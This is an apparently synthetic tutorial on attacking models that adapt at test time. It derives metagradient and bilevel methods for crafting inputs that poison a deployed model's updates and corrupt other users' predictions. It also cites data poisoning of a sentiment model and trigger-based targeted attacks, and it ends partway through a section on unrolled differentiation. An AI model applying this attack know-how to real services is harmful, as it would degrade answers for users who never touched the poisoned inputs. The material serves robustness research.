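# Attacks on models that learn while in use: optimising inputs against the model's own update rule

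## Background: models that learn from the inputs they serve

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on a collection of examples, then freeze it before anyone uses it. An *adapting model* keeps changing its parameters or internal statistics in response to the inputs it serves, mostly because those inputs differ from its training data, such as when dirt collects on a camera or a hospital buys a different scanner. The *update rule* is the procedure that turns the model's current state and the new inputs into its next state. Anyone who can send inputs to such a model has some influence over how it changes, and an *update attack* uses inputs chosen for that influence.

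### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

The parameters of a model, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers that fix how it turns an input $x$ into an output. An image classifier may have millions of them. A *loss* $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct answer $y$. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class, so a confident mistake costs a great deal and a confident correct answer almost nothing. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training consists of many small moves in the opposite direction:

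$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size.

An attacker can also differentiate the loss with respect to the input $x$ while holding the parameters $\theta$ fixed. The resulting gradient shows which pixels to lighten and which to darken to make the model perform worse.

### Static adversarial examples

A *static adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model with fixed parameters misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why slight changes are enough. If each of the $n$ input values in a linear score $w^\top x$ can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. This changes the score by $\varepsilon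 m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, a change too small to notice moves the score by more than 10. Neural networks behave linearly enough for the same argument to apply, and a single step along the sign of the gradient often makes them misclassify the input. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this step produced error rates of 99.9% in a shallow classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

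*Projected gradient descent* (PGD), the standard way to find such examples, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by writing down a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The attack starts from a random point inside that set around $x$ and iterates

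$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step has carried it out, which for a per-pixel limit just means clipping. (The attack climbs the loss; "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.)

A model's measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches. One of the 2017 networks, trained to resist attack on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against a single gradient-sign step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so a one-step test would have overstated its robustness by about ten points compared with the twenty-step attack. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered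 tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Isolated points with higher loss may still exist, and the evidence covers only problems in which $\theta$ is constant.

### What changes when the model updates

An adapting model applies an update rule $U$ to change its parameters $\theta$ using each batch $B$ of inputs that arrive together. It then answers a query $x_v$ from its updated state, $f(x_v; U(\theta, B))$. Because $B$ may contain inputs from several people, an attacker who controls one of those inputs can influence the answer to $x_v$ without changing $x_v$ itself. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trace this weakness to the loss of independence between predictions, which their Distribution Invading Attack exploits.

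Most of the evidence comes from *test-time adaptation*, the practice of updating a trained model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, usually to cope with a change in the data. Most methods use one of two kinds of update.

The simpler one re-estimates batch-normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which take each channel of internal activations, subtract a mean $\mu$, divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

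$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Batch normalisation usually freezes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at values estimated during training. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) notes that one benefit of this is that each prediction is independent of the other inputs in the batch. The paper's method loses that independence by recomputing both statistics from the current batch, but when fog or blur shifts the activations, recomputing brings them back into the range the later layers were trained on.

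An outsider can use this to change how the model processes someone else's input. Suppose one channel has the values 1, 2, 3 and 2 across a batch of four, and the victim's input produced the 3. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the victim's normalised value is +1.41. If the sender of the last input replaces it with one that produces 10, the mean becomes 4 and the standard deviation about 3.54. The victim's value becomes −0.28, changing sign although the victim's image is the same. A real network repeats this calculation in every channel of every normalisation layer, and changes in one layer affect the next.

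People accept the exposure because the gain is large. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested the method on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs degraded by 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Its usual score divides a model's error by that of an older network, AlexNet, and lower is better. Re-estimation took a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 62.2%. Across 25 architectures the improvement was often around ten points, though it vanished for models pre-trained on 3.5 billion images. With small batches the estimates are noisy, so Schneider and colleagues mix old and new:

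$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

and likewise for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of images in the batch and $N$ acts as a number of imaginary training images. The fraction $n/(N+n)$ is also the weight that the senders of a batch, honest or otherwise, have in the normalisation.

The other common update takes a gradient step that lowers prediction entropy. The unlabelled inputs come with no correct answer, so there is no cross-entropy to reduce. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, reduce instead the entropy of the model's own predictions,

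$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

averaged over the batch. An even split between two classes has entropy 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so the step makes the model more confident. Tent re-estimates the normalisation statistics as well, but the gradient step moves only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, less than 1% of the parameters. By default it comes after the prediction, which means that the gradient step first affects the following batch. On ImageNet-C the method reached an average error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for re-estimated statistics alone and 50.2% for the best training-time method then available. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a line of successors, including one that updates only on inputs whose entropy is already below a threshold.

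Tent uses lower entropy as a stand-in for correctness. Wang and colleagues justify this by showing that on corrupted images, confident predictions are more often right. But entropy is computed without labels, so a confident wrong answer scores as well as a confident right one. The stand-in can fail even without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a handwritten-digit classifier to photographed house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. An attacker can look for inputs that make the stand-in fail in a chosen way.

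Changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ accumulate from batch to batch. Statistics computed afresh for each batch affect only that batch, but some methods also keep a running average of them, which carries over to later batches.

### Meta-learning, and the same idea reversed

Test-time adaptation mostly bolts an update onto a model that was trained without one in mind. *Meta-learning* trains the model so that its update will work. Its best-known form is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced for learners that must pick up a new task from a handful of examples. Training runs over many small tasks, each of which might be to tell five unfamiliar kinds of object apart. Every task supplies a *support set*, the few labelled examples the model adapts to, and a *query set*, the examples it must then classify. From shared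 starting parameters $\theta$ the model takes an inner step on the support set,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{support}}(\theta).$$

MAML then measures the loss of the adapted parameters on the query set and moves the starting point so that this later loss falls, summed over tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_{\text{tasks}} L_{\text{query}}(\theta').$$

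Here $\beta$ is the outer step size. The outer step differentiates through the gradient in $\theta'$, which requires an extra backward pass through the network.

A *metagradient* is the gradient of something measured after learning with respect to something fixed before it. MAML computes it with respect to the starting parameters, while an attacker computes it with respect to the data. For a learner with a single parameter, let the support loss be $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$, so that one inner step with learning rate $\alpha$ gives $\theta' = (1-\alpha)\theta + \alpha x$, and let the query loss be $\tfrac12(\theta' - q)^2$. The metagradient with respect to the starting point is $(1-\alpha)(\theta' - q)$, and MAML moves $\theta$ against it to lower the query loss. The metagradient with respect to the support example is $\alpha(\theta' - q)$, and the attacker moves $x$ along it to raise the query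 loss. Suppose $\theta = 0$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $q = 1$. With a clean example $x = 1$, the learner moves to 0.5 and its query loss is 0.125. The metagradient for $x$ is −0.25, so the attacker lowers $x$. If the attacker can change $x$ by at most 0.3, the same update rule moves the learner only to 0.35, and the query loss rises to about 0.21.

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) applied this reversal to deep networks. The attack aims to make a classifier give one particular, unaltered image a label the attacker chooses. To do this, the attacker changes a few training images almost imperceptibly and keeps their correct labels. The method simulates two training steps on the altered data, computes the attacker's loss, and differentiates back through both steps to adjust the images.

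Unlike MAML's designers, who control both the inner and outer steps, a poisoner does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which it will be trained on the data. Huang and colleagues found that images tuned on one *surrogate*, a model the attacker uses in place of the victim, overfitted to that surrogate and failed on other models. They therefore averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. The resulting images worked against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch and Google's commercial AutoML service, whose internals the researchers could not see.

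In an update attack, the model's learning is the inner problem and the attacker's optimisation is the outer one. The literature on static examples uses "inner" and "outer" the other way round. Mądry and colleagues, for example, train robust networks by solving a nested problem, with the attack as the inner problem and training as the outer one.

### Evasion, poisoning, and poisoning during use

Three kinds of attack are easy to run together, since all of them feed a model altered inputs.

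| | Evasion | Poisoning a training set | Poisoning an update during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The query itself | Examples the developers will train on | Inputs sent to the deployed model |
| When the model learns from it | Never | Before deployment, often over many passes | While in use, usually in one pass |
| Whose answer goes wrong | That of the altered query | Those of later, unaltered queries | Those of other people's unaltered queries, in the same batch or later |

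NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies evasion as a deployment-stage attack and poisoning as a training-stage attack, and observes that research mostly assumes one stage or the other. An adapting model has no clear boundary between the two stages. An update attack happens during deployment but works like poisoning, so its timing does not determine its type. A better test is whether the alteration directly causes a wrong answer on the altered input, or causes damage by changing the model.

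Researchers disagree about whether poisoning a model during use is harder than poisoning its training data. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, argue that it is harder because the model typically passes over each input once, updates only some of its parameters, and keeps learning from benign inputs in between, while every poisoned input requires a query. Wu and colleagues consider their attack easier to mount because it needs only unlabelled test inputs and no access to a training set. Both can be right, since poisoned inputs are easier to submit during use but each has less time to affect the model. Cong and colleagues still cut the accuracy of a classifier that adapts by predicting the rotation angle of incoming images from 76.20% to 41.83%, using ten poisoned inputs crafted on a surrogate model.

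### Where such models stand in 2026

Later work has both lowered and raised estimates of the danger. Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see everyone else's inputs. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, benchmarked existing attacks under more realistic assumptions and found adapting models more robust than earlier results had suggested. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, assumed a *grey-box* attacker, one with partial knowledge of the victim, who has the originally released model but knows neither the update rule nor the other users' inputs. Their attack redirects only inputs that carry a chosen visual trigger, succeeds about 90% of the time, and leaves the overall spread of predictions close to normal, but it requires the attacker's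 inputs to share a batch with the victim's.

Updating during use has spread from image classifiers to sequence models. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on architectures in which the model stores what it has read in "fast weights". The model updates these weights by gradient steps as it moves through a text, while its other parameters stay fixed. The paper's language models have 124 million and 760 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The fast weights return to a learned starting value before each new sequence, so an attacker would have to place the harmful text in the same sequence as the text it is meant to affect.

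## Stating the attack: who controls what, and the nested optimisation problem

An input can change another user's answer only if both users' inputs are processed in the same batch, in the same sequence or with the same long-lived parameters. A tester therefore has to establish how the service runs before computing an attack. Two teams that make different assumptions about this can correctly report very different damage from attacks on the same update rule.

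### A game with a referee

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, set those assumptions out as a game. They were studying models that update as a defence, in the hope that learning from perturbed inputs would help the model classify them. One round has five moves:

1. The defender trains a base model on labelled data.
2. The attacker receives a clean test batch with its labels, together with the training data, the base model and the update rule, and perturbs each input within an agreed limit.
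3. The attacker hands over the perturbed inputs without the labels.
4. The defender runs the update rule on them, which gives a new model.
5. A referee scores the new model on those same perturbed inputs, using the true labels.

If the update rule returns the base model unchanged, this is the ordinary game of static adversarial examples.

In this version the attacker controls the whole batch and the referee scores the attacker's own inputs. For a shared service, Nguyen and Nguyen instead split each batch into the attacker's inputs, the victims' inputs and everyone else's, and judge the attack by what happens to the victims. The attacker can neither read nor edit a victim's input, but may have influenced it from outside, for instance by putting a sticker on an object that the victim's camera later photographs. Wu and colleagues mostly set no limit on perturbations beyond requiring a valid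 image, because the image that the model gets wrong is one the attacker never touched. Su and colleagues instead limit the number of queries the attacker can send, counting harmless ones as well as harmful ones, and don't let the attacker fill the whole stream.

### Many rounds

When an attack on a deployed model runs over many rounds, the outcome depends on details that Chen and colleagues found were unclear or overlooked in earlier work.

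An input can affect its own answer through the update only if the model updates before it answers. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that works in this order. The model first trains on the incoming image by predicting how far it has been rotated, then classifies it. Tent by default answers before its gradient step. A tester who attacks that step and measures only the current batch will therefore find no effect, even if the attack is strong, unless the operator runs a second pass after the update.

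Who an attack can affect also depends on what the model keeps between inputs. Sun and colleagues tested their method both ways. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on an image, classifies it and discards the new parameters. The online version takes one step per image and carries the updated parameters over to the next. Designers have a good reason to want the online version, because on some ImageNet-C corruptions its accuracy was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000 images. *Test-Time Training for Speech Enhancement* (2025) draws the same distinction for noisy recordings and adds a variant that updates on the current recording plus the previous four, so each recording contributes to up to five updates. A model that updates on one input and then resets exposes only the sender of that input.

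It is hard to measure how much persistence adds to an attack. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares an attacker who poisons a single batch after a run of clean ones with an attacker who poisons every batch. Each poisoned batch has 40 malicious images out of 200. When the attacks aimed to cause errors of any kind, Tent's error on honest CIFAR-10-C images was 28.1% in the first case and 35.7% in the second. Park and colleagues attribute such rises to accumulated damage. But the error of plain re-estimated statistics also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, and that method, as they define it, starts afresh with every batch, so accumulation can explain only part of Tent's increase. For attacks on one chosen image, persistence hardly mattered, with the success rate against Tent going from 72.4% to 74.2%.

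If the model does keep state, the attacker may or may not be able to see it. Chen and colleagues call these the leaking and non-leaking games. An attacker who knew the starting model and every input could replay the updates to work out the current parameters, but other users' inputs and any random numbers used in the updates are usually hidden. Black-box attacks are also harder, because many of them estimate a gradient by sending many slightly different queries to the same fixed model, and, as Su and colleagues point out, an adapting model changes with each query.

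Random numbers matter most when the model draws them after the attacker has committed to an input. Test-Time Training does this in a small way, by randomly cropping and flipping its practice images. Chen and colleagues went much further, retraining a network from scratch on each new test set, with fresh random weights and with adversarial examples in its training data. On CIFAR-10, the network was 54.1% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 45.3% for a fixed network trained the same way. The attacker had to find inputs that would fool a network that had not yet been trained, and practised on ten retrained copies. Practising on more copies might have made the attack stronger.

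The attacker may also control the order of the inputs. In the naturally ordered game, the attacker must pass batches on in the order they arrive, while in the adversarially ordered game, the attacker can save inputs up and choose which go together. Chen and colleagues tested the difference on DENT, a defence that minimises entropy on each batch and then resets. In natural order, their best attack left one DENT-protected network 59.3% accurate, slightly above the 58.0% it scored as a fixed model. When the attacker could collect up to 256 perturbed images and send them sorted by label, accuracy fell to 50.3%. All seven networks they tested this way were less accurate than their fixed versions. Because DENT carries nothing from batch to batch, the damage must have come from the make-up of each batch. A likely cause is a term in DENT's loss that rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes,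 because a sorted batch of 128 images holds only about half of the ten classes.

The four set-ups differ mainly in whose answers a single input can change:

| System | When it answers | What it carries forward | Whose answers one input can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Time Training, standard | After updating | Nothing | Its own |
| Test-Time Training, online | After updating | The updated feature layers | Its own and later ones |
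| Tent, default | Before the gradient step | Scales and shifts | The current batch's, through the statistics; later batches', through the gradient step |
| DENT | After updating | Nothing | Those in the same batch |

### The bilevel problem

Let $A$ be the attacker's inputs, $S$ the set the attacker may choose them from, $H$ the honest inputs in the same batch, and $Q$ the queries whose answers the attacker wants to spoil. The attack is then a *bilevel optimisation*, an optimisation problem that contains the solution of another as a constraint:

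$$\max_{A \in S}\; L_{\text{att}}(\theta^*, Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta, A \cup H).$$

The constraint is the inner problem, and $L_{\text{adapt}}$ is the model's adaptation loss, such as prediction entropy. The attacker's objective $L_{\text{att}}$ may be the model's error on $Q$. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, $L_{\text{att}}$ may instead be the negative of the loss measured against that answer.

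The nested form comes from research on poisoned training sets. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues stated it for classifiers with any number of classes in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). They made it manageable by optimising one poisoned example at a time with its label fixed. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still presents the problem in this form.

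For adapting models the $\arg\min$ is misleading in two ways. The model seldom gets anywhere near the minimum, and Wu and colleagues note that most test-time adaptation methods take a single gradient step per batch. The minimum may also not be unique, in which case the formula does not say which model the attacker faces. Muñoz-González and colleagues deal with this by evaluating the attack on the solution that the learner actually reaches. It is simpler to write the update rule $U$ into the problem directly, and to average over whatever the attacker cannot see:

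$$\max_{A \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{H,\,r}\big[\,L_{\text{att}}(U(\theta, A \cup H, r),\, Q)\,\big],$$

where $r$ stands for the random numbers in the update. The choices from the previous section now have places in the formula. If the model answers first, any damage done by the gradient step has to show up in a $Q$ from a later batch. If state persists, $\theta$ already depends on earlier rounds, and if that state does not leak, the attacker has to guess $\theta$ or average over it too. Control over the order lets the attacker choose which inputs make up $A \cup H$. In the game of Chen and colleagues there is no $H$, and $Q$ is $A$ itself.

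### One gradient step

Suppose the attacker controls a single input $x$, the model takes one step of size $\eta$,

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta, x),$$

and the attacker cares about a separate query $q$. The input $x$ affects $q$ only by way of $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{att}}(\theta', q) = -\eta\,\big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta, x)\big]\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}(\theta', q).$$

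The last factor shows which parameter changes would worsen the model's performance on the query. The bracket is the *mixed second derivative* of the adaptation loss with respect to the parameters and the input. It has one row per input value and one column per parameter, and each entry measures how much a small change in that input value alters the gradient for that parameter. The minus sign is there because the model steps against its gradient. The bracket uses the old parameters, and the last factor uses the new ones.

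That bracket is too large to store for a photograph and a network with millions of parameters, but only its product with the last factor matters. Software can compute this product by taking the dot product of the adaptation gradient with that factor, treating the factor as a constant, and differentiating the result with respect to $x$.

The mixed derivative would still appear if the model trained all the way to a minimum instead of taking just one step. The formula that Muñoz-González and colleagues give for that case has the same form, with the inverse of the loss's second derivative with respect to the parameters in place of $\eta$.

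Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, approximated a full training run with a single gradient step, because differentiating through the full run was impractical. The approximation was crude but still useful: fifty examples added to a training set of 67,439 made a sentiment classifier label 49% of negative sentences containing a certain film title as positive, although none of the fifty mentioned the film. The one-step formula is exact when the target model adapts by taking a single step.

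A rougher version is easier to picture. For a small $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{att}}(\theta', q) \approx L_{\text{att}}(\theta, q) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}(\theta, q) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta, x).$$

If $L_{\text{att}}$ is the ordinary loss on the query, the update helps when the two gradients point in similar directions and hurts when they point in opposite ones. Sun and colleagues proved that, for convex models, test-time training helps when the gradients of the practice task and the real task are correlated. An attacker looks for inputs that break this correlation. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a poisoning method based on the same idea, which matches the gradient on the poisoned data to the gradient of the attacker's objective. The method needed little enough computation to allow the first targeted poisoning of a network trained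 from scratch on ImageNet.

### A model with one parameter

All of this can be checked by hand on a model that predicts $wx$ and uses 1 as the target for every input, with loss $\tfrac12(wx-1)^2$. The gradient in $w$ is $x(wx-1)$. The model starts at $w = 1$ and takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$. The honest query is the input 1 with label 1, which the model predicts exactly before the update.

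| Input $x$ | Loss on $x$ before the update | Gradient in $w$ | New $w$ | Loss on the honest query afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.25 | 1.025 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

The inputs 0 and 2 fool the original model equally, with a loss of 0.5 each, so a static attack has no reason to prefer one. Their effects on learning are nothing alike. With $x = 0$ the prediction is 0 whatever $w$ is, so the model has nothing to correct and $w$ stays at 1. With $x = 2$ the prediction is too high, $w$ drops to 0.8, and the honest query now gets the answer 0.8. (The input 0 also shows the trouble with $\arg\min$, since every value of $w$ minimises the loss on it.)

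At $x = 2$, the mixed derivative is $2wx - 1 = 3$, so the new parameter changes at a rate of $-0.1 \times 3 = -0.3$ as $x$ grows. The loss on the honest query changes with the new parameter at a rate of $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. The attacker's gradient is the product of these two rates, 0.06. It is positive, so raising $x$ further would increase that loss.

Anyone who implements this gradient for a real model should check it by finite differences, and the same check can be applied to this example. At $x = 2.01$ the new parameter is 0.79699 and the query loss is 0.0206065. At $x = 1.99$ they are 0.80299 and 0.0194065. Dividing the difference in loss, 0.0012001, by the difference in $x$, 0.02, gives a gradient of 0.0600.

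The attacker's gradient is $0.01\,x(x-1)(2x-1)$, which is zero at the honest input $x = 1$. An attacker who starts there, as seems natural, gets no direction to move in. The gradient vanishes because the model already fits the query perfectly, so the query loss has zero gradient with respect to $w$. The mixed derivative, which multiplies it, equals 1 at that point. The rougher dot-product formula uses the query's gradient at the old parameters, which is also zero, so it predicts no damage from any input, including $x = 2$.

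A random start lets the search begin, but the attacker may need to try more than one. Suppose the attacker may change the input by at most 1. A search that starts at 1.01 follows the gradient up to 2, where the query loss is 0.02. A search that starts at 0.99 moves down to 0.5 and stops there because the mixed derivative is zero, leaving a loss 64 times smaller. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead initialise their poisoned points by copying training examples and flipping the labels, but a test-time attacker usually has no labels to flip. Real classifiers rarely have a query loss of exactly zero, so their gradients at an honest start are more often tiny than zero.

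The attack is much weaker when the attacker's input shares a batch with honest ones. If the batch contains nine honest inputs of 1 and the attacker's 2, and the model averages their gradients, $w$ falls only to 0.98 and the query loss is 0.0002, a hundredth of the loss when the attacker's input is alone. If the model resets after every batch, the loss never exceeds that. If the model keeps its parameters and the attacker sends another 2 with each batch, $w$ drifts towards 0.846, where the honest inputs' gradients cancel the attacker's. The loss there is about 0.012, roughly sixty times the loss after a single batch.

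### When the attacked input is also the one classified

In the game of Chen and colleagues, the referee scores the same inputs that the model has just learned from. The input then acts twice, once through the update and once directly as the thing to classify, and the gradient gains a term:

$$\frac{d}{dx}L_{\text{att}}(\theta', x) = \underbrace{\nabla_x L_{\text{att}}(\theta', x)}_{\text{direct}} \;-\; \eta\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta, x)\big]\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}(\theta', x).$$

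The direct term is the gradient from a static attack, computed on the updated model. In the one-parameter example at $x = 2$, it is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. The path through the update contributes $-0.3 \times 1.2 = -0.36$, so the true gradient is 0.12. The update works against the attacker here because the model has learned from the altered input with the correct answer, which reduced its loss on that input from 0.5 to 0.18.

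The two terms can also have opposite signs. At $x = 2.5$ the direct term is +0.35 and the other is −0.56. An attacker who looks only at the updated model would increase $x$, and the model's next update would more than undo the gain. Chen and colleagues met the same difficulty with real networks. Attacking the latest updated model, letting the defender update on the result, and repeating was often weak, because an input that fools one model may not fool the model produced by updating on it. Their Greedy Model Space Attack instead targets the whole series of models, and it does not differentiate the update.

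### Why the second derivatives have to stay

Mixed derivatives take extra computation, but an attacker who leaves them out has no gradient left for optimising the input. In meta-learning, by contrast, Finn and colleagues found that MAML performed nearly as well on a standard few-shot image benchmark when they left out all second derivatives, and the network computation ran about a third faster.

MAML differentiates with respect to the starting parameters, for which

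$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \theta} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}.$$

*Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) describes first-order MAML, which replaces this expression with the identity $I$. The resulting gradient is still useful because the update changes the parameters only slightly. In the example at $x = 2$, the exact gradient with respect to the starting $w$ is −0.12, while the approximation gives −0.2, which is too large in magnitude but has the right sign. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats the difference as an added error and works out when training can tolerate it.

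For the attacker's input there is no identity to fall back on:

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial x} = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_x L_{\text{adapt}}.$$

The input affects the new parameters only through the gradient step, so dropping the mixed derivative changes 0.06 to exactly 0. Finn and colleagues suggested that the shortcut works partly because common networks are locally almost linear, which would make second derivatives small. This reasoning doesn't justify the shortcut for the attacker, because a model can be linear in the input and in the parameters separately and still have a large mixed derivative. For example, the mixed derivative of $wx$ is 1.

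This mistake is easy to make in code, since it only takes treating the model's gradient step as a constant. With a separate query, the attacker's gradient is then zero and someone will notice. If the model also classifies the attacked input, the direct term remains, so the optimiser still runs, the loss still changes, and a static attack looks like a test of the update. A finite-difference check catches the mistake. In the example, the code would report a slope of 0.48, while the true slope is 0.12.

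Wu and colleagues left out the inner gradient step in most of their experiments, and their attack still worked. Their target models re-estimate normalisation statistics from the batch, and a batch mean depends on each input through an ordinary first derivative, so the attacker can still compute a useful gradient without the inner step. Su and colleagues object that poisoned inputs found this way may be tailored to the current batch's statistics, and so reveal little about harm to the parameters the model keeps. Some models also have no batch statistics to exploit. Wu and colleagues note that attacks on networks without batch normalisation need the inner step, and Sun and colleagues built Test-Time Training on group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image.

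## Computing the gradient through the update: memory, time and instability

A single update gives the attacker one mixed derivative to compute, but many adapting models take more than one step. Standard Test-Time Training takes ten on an image before classifying it, and Tent takes one for every batch in a stream that may contain hundreds. An early input therefore affects a later answer through a long chain of parameter settings, and the attacker has to backpropagate through the whole chain. This requires memory to store the chain or time to recompute it. The resulting gradient may also be too small or too large to use, even if it is correct.

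### Ten updates in the one-parameter model

The model from the previous section predicts $wx$, uses 1 as its target and starts at $w = 1$. Its update rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta x(w_t x - 1) = (1 - \eta x^2)\,w_t + \eta x.$$

If the model updates repeatedly on the same input, a small change in $w_t$ changes $w_{t+1}$ by $1 - \eta x^2$ times as much. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $x = 2$, that factor is 0.6. Over ten steps it compounds to about 0.006, so raising the starting weight by 0.1 would raise the final weight by only 0.0006. By then the model has nearly settled at $w = 0.5$, where its prediction equals the target, so the starting weight hardly matters and the metagradient is said to *vanish*.

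With $x = 5$ the factor is −1.5, so every update overshoots. The weight goes from 1 to −1, then 2, then −2.5, and after ten steps it is about 46. A small change in the starting weight flips sign at each step and grows to about 58 times its original size after ten steps, so the metagradient *explodes*.

The attacker changes $x$, which enters at every step, so the derivative of the final weight is a sum with one term per step:

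$$\frac{dw_T}{dx} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (1-\eta x^2)^{T-1-t}\,\big[-\eta\,(2w_t x - 1)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the one-step derivative given earlier, evaluated at the current weight, and the power propagates its effect through the remaining steps. At $x = 2$ and $T = 10$, the sum is −0.269. The last step contributes 38% of it, the last three steps together 75%, and the first step about 1%. At $x = 5$, the sum is about 310, and each of the ten steps contributes between 28 and 35.

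In a real network the factor is a matrix, $I - \eta\nabla^2_\theta L$, which shrinks changes in some directions and enlarges them in others. It enlarges them in directions where the loss curves downwards, or curves upwards more sharply than $2/\eta$. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) derives an upper bound on how abruptly a meta-learner's metagradient can change. The bound grows exponentially with the number of inner steps, but it is a worst case, and the example at $x = 2$ is far milder.

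### Unrolling everything

The most direct method is *unrolling*: write out the update steps as one long computation and differentiate through all of them. For $T$ updates on the same input the attacker's objective is

$$L_{\text{att}}\big(U(\cdots U(U(\theta_0, x), x)\cdots, x),\, q\big),$$

and automatic differentiation, the software that trains networks, can handle this like any other function. It records the result of every elementary operation on the way forward, then applies the chain rule on the way back.

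The gradient is exact up to rounding. The trouble is the record. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, put the memory at roughly

$$T \times (|A| + |\theta| + |v|),$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the activations from one step, $|\theta|$ that of the parameters and $|v|$ that of anything else the optimiser carries, such as momentum. A single training step of a large model often fills the accelerator already. Even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits, differentiating through the whole of training this way would take terabytes, according to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*.

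Forward-mode differentiation computes derivatives alongside the computation, without storing a record of it, but needs one pass for every input value. This suits an attacker who adjusts only a few numbers, such as the position and brightness of a sticker, but a photograph with 150,528 colour values would need 150,528 passes.

### Storing one state per step

An update rule has a structure that plain unrolling ignores. Each step depends on the past only through the current state $s_t$, meaning the parameters and whatever else carries over, so $s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t)$. Step-wise differentiation runs the learner once and saves every state. It then works backwards, one step at a time, with a vector $a_t$ that holds the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to $s_t$:

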